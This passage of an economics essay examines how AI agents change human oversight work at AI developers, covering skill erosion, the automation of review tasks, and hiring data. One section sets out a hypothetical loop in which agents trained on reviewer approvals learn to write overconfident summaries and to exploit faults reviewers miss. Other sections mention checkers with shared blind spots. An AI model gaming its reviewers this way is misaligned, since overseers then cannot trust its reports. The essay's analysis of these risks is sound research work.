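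The outcome depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Suppose the novice produces 100 and the expert 300, a ratio of 3. If better AI raises those figures to 150 and 360, the ratio falls to 2.4 and that is no longer certain. Training then gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end the career path. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) illustrates this with a law firm whose juniors start on harder work and finish training sooner, leaving the partners less time to profit from them.

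AI developers are richer than most law firms and could pay for training, but rivals could then hire the people they trained. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano notes that technology companies were offering senior AI researchers packages of up to $100 million while cutting entry-level jobs. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a similar problem for existing staff. A firm can give up some output to keep people in practice for when AI fails, but this also makes them more valuable to other employers. Worker mobility therefore affects both how much practice a firm provides and who gets it.

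Training can also get worse without any fall in junior hiring. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, combines the task-based framework with a model in which novices learn from the experts they work for. Suppose automation reduces the number of assistants a company's best auditor needs from six to three. The other three find jobs with weaker auditors and learn less from them. Output rises at first, but the next generation of experts is worse. Automation can have the opposite effect if it lets the best experts supervise more projects and therefore more novices. New tasks that need a lot of human labour also help, because the best experts hire more people to do them. Oversight could therefore help replenish the skill it depends on if it creates many junior jobs under good auditors. Unlike Acemoglu and colleagues' model, Ide's has both generations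 and experts of unequal ability, and in it adding senior experts doesn't remove the problem.

### How agents' design weakens their overseers

Reviewers can also have the necessary skill and fail to use it. Gan and Gan distinguish a reviewer who has lost competence from one who hasn't followed the current situation and one who defers to the tool. Their model covers only the first, although their tests can also reveal deference. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents encourage all three problems, and that overseeing agents gradually makes people worse at overseeing them.

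Overseeing an agent is hard partly because the person doing it usually also wants the work finished. The agent presents a plan before the person has formed a view, which makes agreement more likely, and the information needed to challenge the plan is scattered across long logs. Bainbridge recommended that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed people can follow, even if this is less efficient. Developers usually design agents to finish tasks quickly, which works against this recommendation.

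Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves the export fix because the summary sounds confident. If the developer trains on that approval as a sign of success, the next agent will write even more confident summaries, which reviewers will find even easier to approve. An agent might also learn which faults reviewers rarely notice.

Nobody has yet shown this loop operating in a deployed agent, and much of the evidence about declining judgement comes from studies of chatbots, essay writing and older kinds of automation. Developers can break the loop by training on independently checked outcomes rather than approvals. The argument is most convincing where they have no such outcomes, as with vague tasks whose results take months to appear.

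### Practice, simulators and the option to stop

The simplest reply is that companies can schedule practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and asking reviewers to record their own verdict before they see the agent's. Gan and Gan suggest a minimum amount of unaided checking, periodic tests, and supervised practice for anyone who falls short, modelled on the rules for nuclear reactor operators. Any of these could maintain skill, but all take time away from output. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the strongest checker drops practice entirely because a little training is cheaper. Companies may therefore not schedule enough practice unless they are required to.

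Simulated work could replace some of the practice people lose when agents take over routine work. Software is well suited to this, because a team can copy a service, plant a fault and see who finds it without harming customers. Bainbridge objected that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, although simulators can teach general strategies for dealing with one. Tests that use planted errors have the same limit, because they measure only how well people find the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. Simulation should therefore protect people's skill at finding familiar faults better than their ability to recognise new ones.

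Other safeguards can reduce the need for human skill. At a 5% false-alarm rate, catching 90% of errors without the usual checker requires a human capability of 8.31. An independent second checker that adds 4 to d′² would reduce this to 4.31, though a similar model may miss the same errors as the first. Reviewers can also be more cautious. If the organisation with the strongest checker accepts false alarms on 20% of sound changes, it catches 50.6% of errors when the checker first fails, up from 21.5%, without extra training.

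The most cautious response is to stop work until the checker is back. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and cheap, as it is for most coding agents but not for an aircraft in flight. This is probably the strongest reply to the whole argument for ordinary software, where a repair such as fixing the export button can wait another day. It works less well when waiting is also dangerous, for example when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. It doesn't work at all if nobody knows that the checker has failed, so the company also has to keep testing the checker on errors it should catch.

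### Where overseers would lose skill first

Diagnosis seems the most vulnerable of the six tasks. Engineers learn how a system behaves by tracing ordinary faults, and agents now trace many of those. The faults left for people are rarer and harder, so engineers get less practice at a more difficult task. The same applies to small corrections, although a team that can easily reverse a change may not need anyone to write a patch in a hurry. Teams rarely decide to retrain a model, so routine work offers little practice at that decision even without agents, and companies would have to pass on the experience deliberately.

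Reviewers still read code every day, but they may increasingly read it alongside an automated checker's verdict. On this view, their results with the checker will improve while their results without it get worse. The loss of skill might not affect pay or hiring until the checker fails, because an employer that values reviewers by their everyday results has little reason to pay for skill it rarely uses. By contrast, good reviewers will become more expensive on both the view that agents raise the value of expertise and the view that checking becomes scarce.

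Bainbridge advises against relying on people for live monitoring. Even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour, so they need an alarm to alert them. But someone who arrives after an alarm doesn't know what the agent has been doing. Manual operators in Bainbridge's time sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the plant. Developers will therefore need people who know the system well enough to catch up, and ways to pause the agent while they do.

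People who specify what agents should do will probably keep that skill longest, because they still have to use it every day. But they might slowly lose their sense of what is difficult to build, which engineers get from building.

Designing tests and audits is the one task that should grow because skill is fading elsewhere. Someone has to plant errors for reviewers to find, judge the reviewers' answers and decide when a reviewer needs more practice. This work also maintains the designers' own skill, since inventing a convincing error takes much of the same knowledge as finding one.

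## The case that oversight tasks are automated in turn

A developer whose reviewers are losing skill can either train them more or train a model to do the reviewing. If developers keep choosing the model, they will automate each oversight task soon after it appears. People will then move from one short-lived task to the next, and there may be fewer tasks each time.

The task-based framework can describe this as a rise in I, the threshold below which machines can do a task. It can't predict how fast the threshold will rise for oversight tasks, because it leaves out some of the ways overseeing a model differs from earlier kinds of work.

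### What the framework holds fixed

The 2019 model treats I, N and the productivity of people and machines at each task as given, so it doesn't explain why people automate some tasks or invent others.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, had already put that decision inside a model. A fixed number of researchers, S, divide their time between automating existing tasks and creating new ones for people:

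yearly rise in I = κI·SI

yearly rise in N = κN·SN

SI and SN add up to S, and κI and κN measure how easy each kind of research is. Researchers do whichever kind is more profitable. Automating a task is profitable when labour is expensive, because the firm saves a worker's pay. Creating a new task is profitable when labour is cheap, because people replace a machine that was doing an older version of the work.

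Suppose 100 researchers are split evenly between automation and creating new tasks, so that I and N each rise by 0.05 a year and people keep half of all tasks. A burst of automation then cuts the human share to 0.4. Output rises by more than wages, labour becomes relatively cheap, and ten researchers switch from automation to new tasks. N now rises by 0.06 a year and I by 0.04, so the human share recovers by 0.02 a year. Returning to half takes at least five years, because the recovery slows as labour becomes more expensive and researchers switch back to automation.

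If the long-run cost of capital is low enough relative to wages, the recovery does not happen, and machines end up doing every task in the model. If automation research becomes permanently easier (a higher κI), the economy settles at a lower human share. Acemoglu and Restrepo concede in a brief for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that nothing guarantees the correcting force will be strong enough.

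That force is probably weak inside a single company, because it works through wages across the whole economy. A company that automates its code review hardly changes what engineers earn elsewhere, so it has no new reason to create new tasks for them.

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that each new task appears at the top of the line of tasks, where people's advantage over machines is greatest, so people do it first. In their model, machines can't do the task until researchers have separately worked out how to automate it. These assumptions were reasonable for older machines, because engineers had to design them for a settled procedure, while people could start on a job before anyone had written the procedure down.

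### Doing the task produces the training data

In the 2018 model, the amount of work people do on a task has no effect on how soon researchers automate it. At an AI developer, that work probably speeds up automation, because reviewers' explanations become training data, as Catalini and colleagues warn. The creation of new tasks (a rise in N) then leads to the automation of more tasks (a rise in I).

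Suppose a developer needs 100,000 human verdicts to train a model to review a new kind of change. A team that gives 1,000 verdicts a week will finish in about two years, and a team twice the size will finish in about one. Hiring more reviewers ends the job sooner, but the total human work is still 100,000 reviews.

The cost of using the model also matters. If machine review starts at c times the cost of human review, and its cost falls g-fold each year, people remain cheaper for

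ln(c) / ln(g) years

With c at 4 and g at 13, that is 0.54 years, or about six and a half months. The values of c and g are illustrative, and estimates of g vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving a problem fell 3.23-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 24.5-fold on another. It also cites other research which found that the price of a given level of performance might be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

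| Yearly fall in the cost of machine review | Human advantage if machine review starts at 4 times the human cost | Human advantage if it starts at 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | 14 months | 47 months |
| 13-fold | 6.5 months | 22 months |
| 24.5-fold | 5 months | 17 months |

A hundredfold cost advantage lasts less than four years even at the slowest of these rates. But this calculation applies only once a model can do the job at some price, and the rate estimates come largely from benchmark problems with known answers. The price of reviewing unfamiliar changes to a live service could fall much more slowly.

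The training data can also go out of date. A new agent makes new mistakes, and verdicts on last year's agent may not help much in catching them. People could then have a steady supply of review work even though each task is eventually automated. If new oversight tasks add 0.2 to the line each year and each stays human for 0.54 years, people hold about 0.11 of the line at any time. For people to hold 0.2, the developer would have to create tasks almost twice as fast.

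### New tasks can start with machines

General-purpose models weaken Acemoglu and Restrepo's assumption that people are the first to do new tasks, because nobody has to design a machine for each one. For example, an engineer might decide that every code change needs a check for data leaking between customers' accounts. An agent could be doing that check the same day, without anyone ever having done it as a job.

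In the earlier worked example, oversight added 0.1 to the line of tasks, people did all of the new tasks, and the wage bill rose from 75 to 90. If people do only a fraction p of the new tasks at first, the labour share is 0.5 + 0.1p. With output still at 150, at least a third of the new tasks must go to people to bring the wage bill back to its original 80. The framework can't determine p, so a developer has to find it by trying a model on each task as it arises.

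People will still be better at some new tasks, such as those that depend on what a salesperson promised a customer in an unrecorded meeting. A developer might also give people a task, such as finding out whether agents hide their mistakes, because it doesn't trust an untested agent to do it.

### A human check and a machine check are different products

The task-based framework adds together human and machine work on a task, as if both produced the same thing. That assumption is reasonable for formatting a file, but checking is different because its value depends on whether the checker notices the agent's mistakes.

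Suppose an agent makes an error in 10 of every 100 changes. The figures below are illustrative, and the last column assumes that the person and the model miss errors independently.

| Checker | Share of errors missed | Faulty changes that get through, per 100 | The same, if a person also reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 30% | 3 | – |
| Independent model | 10% | 1 | 0.3 |
| Model that shares the agent's blind spots | 60% | 6 | 1.8 |

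A human reviewer stops 0.7 faulty changes per 100 when reviewing after the independent model, and 4.2 when reviewing after the model with shared blind spots. In the task-based framework, a firm that adds machines always gets more of the task done, but running the same flawed checker five more times might catch nothing new.

Comparing prices alone could therefore mislead a developer. If a human check costs $50, a machine check costs $1 and each faulty change does $2,000 of damage, the average total cost per change is $110 with the person, $21 with the independent model and $121 with the flawed model. Both models cost $1 per check and return the same kind of verdict, so the developer has to measure which errors get through to tell them apart.

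Human reviewers can still be worth paying after machines become much cheaper, even if they review less well, because they make different mistakes from the agent. They lose this advantage if developers learn to train machine checkers whose mistakes don't overlap with the agent's.

### Pay when computing power can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, takes automation to its limit. Restrepo, who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in economic terms. It exists when a finite amount of computing power, or compute, can do any valuable work. The quantity of a type of work that gets done is

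X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the compute assigned to the work, and α is how much compute it takes to match one unit of labour. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every type of work and that total compute grows without limit.

Bottleneck work is work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, or whose value rises without limit if it doesn't expand. Restrepo suggests it might include producing energy, advancing science and making decisions. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level without holding back growth or becoming ever more expensive. It might include hospitality, design and the work of judges and academic economists.

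In the long run, compute does every type of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it too. The supply of people is roughly fixed, so if they were the only source of some essential work, they would eventually hold up everything else. It is therefore worth using compute there as well. This is compatible with comparative advantage, which seems to imply that people would specialise. Restrepo points out that the original theory of trade never required both countries to specialise, because a large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price.

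A person's pay then depends on how much compute their work saves. Suppose a unit of compute is worth $5, and matching an hour of an engineer's work takes 10 units in code review and 20 in diagnosing agents' failures. The engineer does diagnosis and earns $100 an hour. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for diagnosis to 8 units, the engineer moves to review and earns $50 an hour. Pay never reaches zero, because the compute saved has other uses. People doing supplementary work that nobody automates earn less than the value of the compute needed to do it, since otherwise the work would be worth automating.

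Pay can hold steady while labour's share of income collapses. If people's work is equivalent to 1 unit of compute and the economy has 1 unit of actual compute, labour's share can be at most 50%. When actual compute grows to 99 units, that maximum falls to 1%.

The path to this limit matters more to someone choosing a career now than the limit itself. If compute is the scarce input, firms automate gradually and wages move smoothly. If algorithms limit automation, firms automate each task as soon as a model can do it. Workers whose skills are still irreplaceable then earn a premium, but lose it suddenly when models can do the last task those skills cover.

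Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, thinks the present looks more like the sudden kind. But compute is also scarce. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in its publication list, *Our latest work*, that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A developer with a model that could review every change might therefore still prefer to use the chips for training or for paying customers.

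### Whether oversight is a bottleneck

Reviewing looks like bottleneck work by Restrepo's definition, though he doesn't classify the oversight of AI agents. If agents make ten times as many changes and the amount of review stays the same, many more changes go unchecked, so each additional review becomes more valuable.

Decisions about retraining are probably bottleneck work too, for a different reason. When a developer runs ten times as many copies of a model, each decision affects ten times as much work, so deciding well becomes more valuable even though the developer doesn't need ten times as many decisions. Restrepo's model implies that developers will eventually use compute for these decisions as well.

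The supplementary part might be work that people want a person to do, such as explaining a serious failure at a public hearing. The economy could keep growing with a fixed amount of this work, and people could keep doing it indefinitely. Restrepo's argument about pay would still apply, so wages for this work wouldn't rise steadily.

Restrepo's assumption that enough compute can make up for any shortcoming of machines fits oversight badly. His example is a tireless AI therapist so capable that patients stop insisting on a human one. But more compute may not help an AI checker that has the same blind spots as the agent it checks. Developers might need a different way of training the checker, and if they don't find one, α for that kind of oversight stays infinite however many chips they own.

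In *Discussion*, a reply to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also doubt that compute can replace every kind of work, such as sport, where people pay to watch human struggle and achievement. They add that this may not matter much for growth, because output can keep expanding if machines do enough of the tasks. A human role that exists because people value human involvement could therefore survive without slowing automation elsewhere. That preference would protect only overseers whose involvement the public or customers care about. It is unlikely to protect the reviewer of a change to the export button, because few customers know who that reviewer is.

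Restrepo and the discussants also disagree about whether workers gain. Restrepo shows that if people and compute are the only scarce inputs, total wages can't fall below their level in an economy with no AI, because some workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. Thompson and colleagues reply that wages should be compared with those in today's partly automated economy, and that a gain over that level is much less certain. They also worry that the owners of AI systems could gain enough political power to pay workers less than those workers add to output. Even if Restrepo's result holds, reviewers' wages can fall while total wages rise.

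The discussants also object that compute may not keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–18. They cite an analysis of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper in many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. At that rate, a machine reviewer that starts at four times the human cost would match it in two years, so vision systems evidently start at a much higher multiple.

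Growth in the compute used by AI developers has not slowed yet. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and expects this to continue until 2030. But training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, so each dollar buys only about 1.4 times as much compute as the year before. Most of the growth therefore comes from higher spending, which supports the discussants' point that it could stop when the spending does.

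### Whether developers could build something else

Acemoglu rejects the idea that technology has to go this way. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans considers the claim that technology has no preordained direction to be the most important one in Acemoglu's book with Simon Johnson. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) similarly treat total automation as one direction among several, and think too much AI research pursues it.

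The Hamilton Project, an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution, reports Acemoglu's view that AI could create many new tasks but is not heading in that direction. It also reports David Autor's test of whether a tool makes human expertise more useful or less necessary. For example, one code review tool might accept or reject each change, while another might trace which customers' data each new line can reach and leave the verdict to the reviewer. A developer could build either from the same model, but the tracing tool would make a knowledgeable reviewer more valuable.

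Acemoglu expects AI to be able to fully replace people in less than 5% of work over the next ten years, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese translation of his July 2026 essay, *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). He blames the industry's preference for automation on its business models, a concentrated market, the pursuit of AGI and technology leaders' low opinion of human skill. His forecast covers the whole economy and is a poor guide to work at AI developers, where agents already write most of the code.

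His proposals include taxing labour and capital equally. Suppose a human review costs $100 before tax and a machine review costs $110. With a 25% tax on labour and 5% on capital, the firm pays $125 for the person and $115.50 for the machine, so it automates even though the machine uses more resources. Equal taxes would reverse that choice, but if the price of machine review fell 13-fold each year, removing a tax gap of this size would delay automation by only about 25 days. To have a lasting effect, taxes would have to change which tools developers build, not just when firms switch to machines.

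Acemoglu also wants markets in which experts can sell high-quality data. Reviewers would then be paid for the examples their work produces, instead of handing them over as part of the job. But a market that encouraged experts to supply more examples could also help developers automate review sooner. The effect depends on whether buyers use the data to build tools for reviewers or to replace reviewers.

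IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026) reports that Acemoglu wants policies to create corporate demand for tools that complement workers and to demonstrate that such tools work. AI developers, unusually, can create that demand themselves, since they both build the tools and employ the people who would use them. But they also have unusually strong reasons to automate, because they can sell a model that can review code.

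Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, answered a series of questions from Acemoglu in October 2026. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) recounts that Acemoglu suspects AI companies are producing "distorted intelligence" by training models on measures that can't fully capture what people want. Acemoglu would keep such systems within safe domains. He also argues that democratic institutions should decide the direction of a technology this important, and that leaving that decision to experts would be dangerous.

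Gans replies that a person always chooses a model's training objective, and that people who rate the model's answers also build their judgement into it. An automated reviewer therefore still applies somebody's standards, though Gans accepts that those people's biases can go unnoticed. If Gans is right, human judgement would remain part of automated oversight, but the few people who set the training objective would decide what counts as acceptable in millions of reviews.

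Gans objects to confining AI because it would discourage experimentation and leave it to a few organisations. He would rather deal with problems after they appear, as societies do with people. This approach relies more on oversight than Acemoglu's does, because somebody has to notice and correct the problems. Confinement can protect customers' accounts even when reviewers are weak, because an agent that can't reach the accounts can't leak them.

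### How long each of the six tasks would stay human

On this view, a developer should expect to automate the oversight tasks that people perform most often first, because those produce the most training data. It should also hire people who can switch tasks. In Restrepo's model, a skill that covers several tasks keeps some of its scarcity value until machines can do all of them, while a narrow skill can lose that value after the release of a single AI model.

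Live monitoring would probably be the first oversight task to be automated. Agents produce far more activity than people can follow, so machine monitoring is attractive even when it is imperfect, and each alarm that a person confirms or dismisses becomes another training example. People would continue to handle the alarms after they had stopped watching the agents directly.

Reviewing would be automated next, though demand for reviewers could rise sharply before it falls. As long as no model can judge whether a change is fit for use, growing output makes each good reviewer more valuable. Skill-biased technical change predicts the same premium, but a new model could end it within months. Developers would then keep some reviewers mainly because people make different mistakes from models, and would want reviewers who form their own view before they see a model's assessment.

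Agents already do much of the ordinary diagnosis, and a fix that stops a crash gives a clear signal for training them to do more. Explaining an agent's behaviour should remain human work for longer, because each new agent can fail in ways that earlier explanations don't cover.

People who design tests and audits would keep getting new tasks, but few of those tasks would last, because agents can soon run each new test and write variations on it. Measuring how much the mistakes of checking models overlap with those of the agents would be a fairly durable job, since a model that shares an agent's blind spot may not be able to detect it.

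Small corrections already need little human work. Decisions to retrain a model are rare, so they produce few examples to learn from, and their effects take months to appear. People will therefore probably keep making these decisions for longer than their economic importance would suggest.

Specifying what agents should do would probably be the last oversight task to be automated. Agents can fill in the details of a request and propose goals of their own, but somebody has to decide whose interests the system serves and which risks are acceptable. Those decisions require knowledge of customers and the authority to choose on the company's behalf. Because one decision can apply to every copy of a model, the work could remain human while employing very few people.

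## Whether employers are asking for oversight skills

The five views lead to different predictions about employers. If agents raise the value of expert skill, hiring and pay should shift towards experienced people. If oversight is a new task, employers should advertise work that nobody did a few years ago. If checking is the scarce input, employers should need more reviewers as agents produce more. If developers automate oversight tasks one by one, demand for reviewers should rise and then fall. Hiring data are least useful for testing the view that automation erodes the skill people need to check it, since that loss may not affect hiring until a checker fails.

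An employer can get more oversight without advertising for it, by having its engineers write less code and review more. Job advertisements and payroll records would not show this change, so interviews and surveys of engineers matter too.

### What job advertisements ask for

Gulati and colleagues studied 8.4 million job advertisements that 596 American public companies posted between 2021 and 2024. They searched for terms such as "ChatGPT", "GitHub Copilot" and "prompt engineer", and found 34,584 advertisements, about one in 240, for jobs that involved generative AI. They then calculated the share of each advertisement's skills that fell into each of ten categories, such as cognitive, social and software skills.

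Cognitive skills, which include problem-solving and critical thinking, made up a larger share of the skills listed in advertisements for AI jobs than in those for other jobs, by 1.2 percentage points. That difference is 43.7% of the average share across all advertisements, but the average is only about 2.8%. For advertisements that list 20 skills, the difference amounts to one extra cognitive skill in every four advertisements.

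This compares different jobs after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, so it may only mean that companies first brought AI into jobs that already involved a lot of analysis. To see whether requirements had changed, Gulati and colleagues compared types of job that came to use AI with other types in the same occupation, before and after the launch. Mentions of cognitive skills did not change significantly. Software skills fell by 8.8% of their average and social skills by 4.5%, while project management rose by 4.1%. That rise is about one extra mention in every 35 advertisements listing 20 skills each, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

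Project management is the category closest to specifying what an agent should do, although it also covers ordinary planning and scheduling. No category corresponds to reviewing AI output or auditing a model. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private, and ends before agents wrote much code. The study is therefore better evidence of how employers adapted to chat assistants than of what they want from people who oversee agents.

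Later studies disagree about whether job advertisements fell more for juniors than for seniors. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) summarises two of them. Westby and colleagues found that advertisements for junior software jobs fell relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's launch, and that employers asked for more experience, problem-solving and communication in the junior jobs that remained. Ando and colleagues used advertisements from 110 economies and found a relative fall in occupations exposed to AI, but the fall was not significantly larger for juniors than for seniors.

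Gan describes research on the Chinese recruitment site Zhaopin, where advertisements in exposed occupations began listing more skills and more complex ones. The work may have become harder, but those jobs were also attracting more applicants, and employers with many applicants can be more selective.

A direct test would be to count AI developers' job advertisements for evaluators, auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) each year. Gupta and Kumar's figure of about 1,500 American advertisements for AI reviewers is a single count across all employers, so it can't show whether AI developers want more of these people than before.

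### Whether jobs are moving from execution to evaluation

Gan had a language model score all 19,265 task descriptions in O*NET, the American government's database of occupations, on a scale from evaluation to execution. Averaging the scores gives each occupation an execution share, which is 62% for the typical white-collar occupation. As a check, four people independently scored 200 randomly chosen tasks. The model's scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of theirs. The people differed from one another by about 24 points out of 100, so the boundary between execution and evaluation is unclear even to careful readers.

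Between 2022 and 2025, white-collar occupations with an execution share ten points higher grew about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly. The gap was the same between 2016 and 2019, and already 0.9 points between 2012 and 2016, so it may not reflect AI shifting work towards evaluation. Gan found no significant break after 2022, but the test could reliably detect only changes of about 0.9 points a year or more, so it could have missed a smaller effect of AI.

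Most of the pattern comes from differences between broad groups of occupations, such as healthcare, management and office support. Across all white-collar occupations, ten extra points of execution was associated with about 7% less employment growth from 2019 to 2025. Within the same broad group, the difference was 1.4%, which could be due to chance. Demand for healthcare and education unrelated to AI may have raised employment in evaluation-heavy jobs.

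Pay moved in the opposite direction from employment. Ten extra points of execution were associated with about 1% more wage growth over the six years. A simple fall in demand for execution should have held wages back. Gan suggests several explanations, including that the lowest-paid workers may have left first, which would raise the average pay of those who stayed.

One of Gan's comparisons is more consistent with an effect of AI. Occupations with both a high execution share and heavy use of Claude shrank by 4.6% between 2022 and 2025, while those low on both grew by 6.9%. But the usage figures start in December 2024, so people may have turned to Claude because their occupations were already shrinking. Occupations high on both also did not do significantly worse than the two separate associations, added together, would predict.

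Gan's employment data count people by occupation, which is the main weakness for the question of oversight. An engineer who stops writing code and starts reviewing it is still counted as a software developer. The execution shares barely differ between the November 2021 and May 2026 versions of O*NET, with a correlation of 0.996. Agents took over most coding at the leading developers during that time, so the official task descriptions probably don't yet reflect this change.

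### Fewer young recruits

The clearest change in employment is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) ranked occupations by their exposure to AI and tracked employment using American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). In July 2025, the gap was 15%.

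Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Employers adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. The declines occurred in occupations where people mainly use Claude to do tasks for them. Where people mainly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over the easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring juniors, while giving experienced staff more leverage. Both skill-biased technical change and the argument from measurability predict something close to this. But employment adjusted and base pay did not, which doesn't fit skill-biased technical change well. Autor and Thompson's version predicts lower entry-level pay for junior engineers and possibly more jobs. Across exposed occupations, young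 people have instead found fewer jobs, without a matching change in pay. Employers may be reluctant to lower starting salaries, and base pay leaves out the shares and bonuses that make up much of the pay at AI developers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these results as a description, not an estimate of AI's effect. The gap narrows when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is stronger in their sample than in national surveys. The pattern persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, so a slump in technology hiring doesn't fully explain it. The main sample includes only firms with records back to January 2021, so it misses companies founded since then, including many AI start-ups.

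A 2025 study by Hosseini and Lichtinger compares firms instead of occupations. According to Gan, they used résumé data on about 65 million American workers to study firms that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at these firms had fallen by about 9% relative to other firms, again because of slower hiring. Senior employment stayed on trend, so the firms were not visibly adding experienced people to supervise the new systems. In comparisons of this kind, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect junior hiring.

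### The remote-work objection

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that it is too early to blame AI for the fall in junior hiring. The jobs most exposed to AI also tend to be ones that people can do from home, and remote work spread at nearly the same time as AI. The correlation between exposure to AI and exposure to remote work is 0.77, according to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a commentary on the study.

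Lambert and Schindler used 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from four countries. When they considered AI exposure alone, an increase of two standard deviations predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. An equal increase in remote-work exposure predicted about the same fall. When they included both, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

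The timing also supports them, since the junior share of new hires began to fall in early 2022 and was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT launched. One plausible reason is that new recruits are harder to train when their colleagues work from home.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found persists after they control for remote work, including with Lambert and Schindler's data. They add that remote work wouldn't explain why the declines occurred where people use AI to automate tasks. One team measures the junior share of new hires, while the other measures the number of young people employed. Because exposure to AI and exposure to remote work are closely related, the answer can also depend on how well the researchers measure each one.

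Remote work probably explains much of the early decline. It explains less convincingly why the gap grew from 15% to 19% in the year to June 2026, when agents were spreading quickly. To the extent that remote work caused the fall in junior hiring, the fall isn't evidence that demand for oversight has changed.

### What managers and AI experts expect

Employment records can't show why an employer chose not to hire someone, so in the summer of 2026 Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine that they needed more capacity for entry-level work over the long term. A random half read about standardised tasks, such as maintaining data. The others read about tasks that require judgement and knowledge of the context, such as interpreting information or handling complicated customer enquiries.

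Managers in the first group rated their likelihood of using AI instead of hiring a junior at 3.2 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. This rating was 0.54 points lower for the more complex tasks. Managers evidently want people to check nearly all of AI's output, since they rated the importance of human review at 4.3 out of 5 even for standardised tasks, and complexity raised that rating by only 0.15.

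Managers do not expect to hire more experienced people to oversee AI. Among firms that employ experienced staff, 24.9% expected AI to reduce their hiring of such staff over the next two years, and only 10.1% expected an increase. For entry-level staff, the figures were 31.3% and 5.5%. Most firms expected no effect on either group. The result for experienced staff contradicts Rost and Stephany's prediction that AI would increase hiring of this group, and suggests that managers plan to get oversight from people they already employ.

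These are stated intentions, and counting firms doesn't show how many jobs each will add or cut. Some managers may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Among firms with falling revenue that expected further falls, 41.9% expected AI to reduce entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms with less clear-cut revenue trends. Among large firms in the information economy, the closest in this sample to AI developers, 43% expected to hire fewer juniors.

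For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers and 52 AI experts about human involvement in 844 tasks, on a five-level scale from none to essential. The experts most often put programmers' tasks at the lowest level and IT project managers' tasks at the second highest. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

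Shao and colleagues then ranked skills in two ways, by the wages of the jobs that use them and by how much human involvement the experts thought the related tasks needed. Analysing information ranked lower by human involvement than by wages, while interpersonal and organisational skills ranked higher. The ten skills needing the most human involvement also included making decisions and judging quality, both of which matter for oversight.

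But a skill can be hard to automate without employers wanting more of it. Gulati and colleagues found that social skills became less prominent in advertisements for the types of job that adopted AI, the opposite of what one would expect from the Stanford ranking. The two studies' results are closer for organising work, since project management became slightly more prominent. The experts also judged the AI of early 2025, using a list of existing tasks that left out any new work created by agents.

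### How engineers' own work has changed

The best evidence from inside an AI developer is Anthropic's (2025) survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, with 53 follow-up interviews. In August 2025 they reported using Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to it. Many described themselves as managers of agents, and one estimated that at least 70% of the job had shifted from writing new code to reviewing and revising code.

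The staff also said 27% of the work they did with Claude was work they would not have done otherwise. This is the productivity effect on a small scale, and somebody has to check the extra work. Some staff spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or understand how the code worked.

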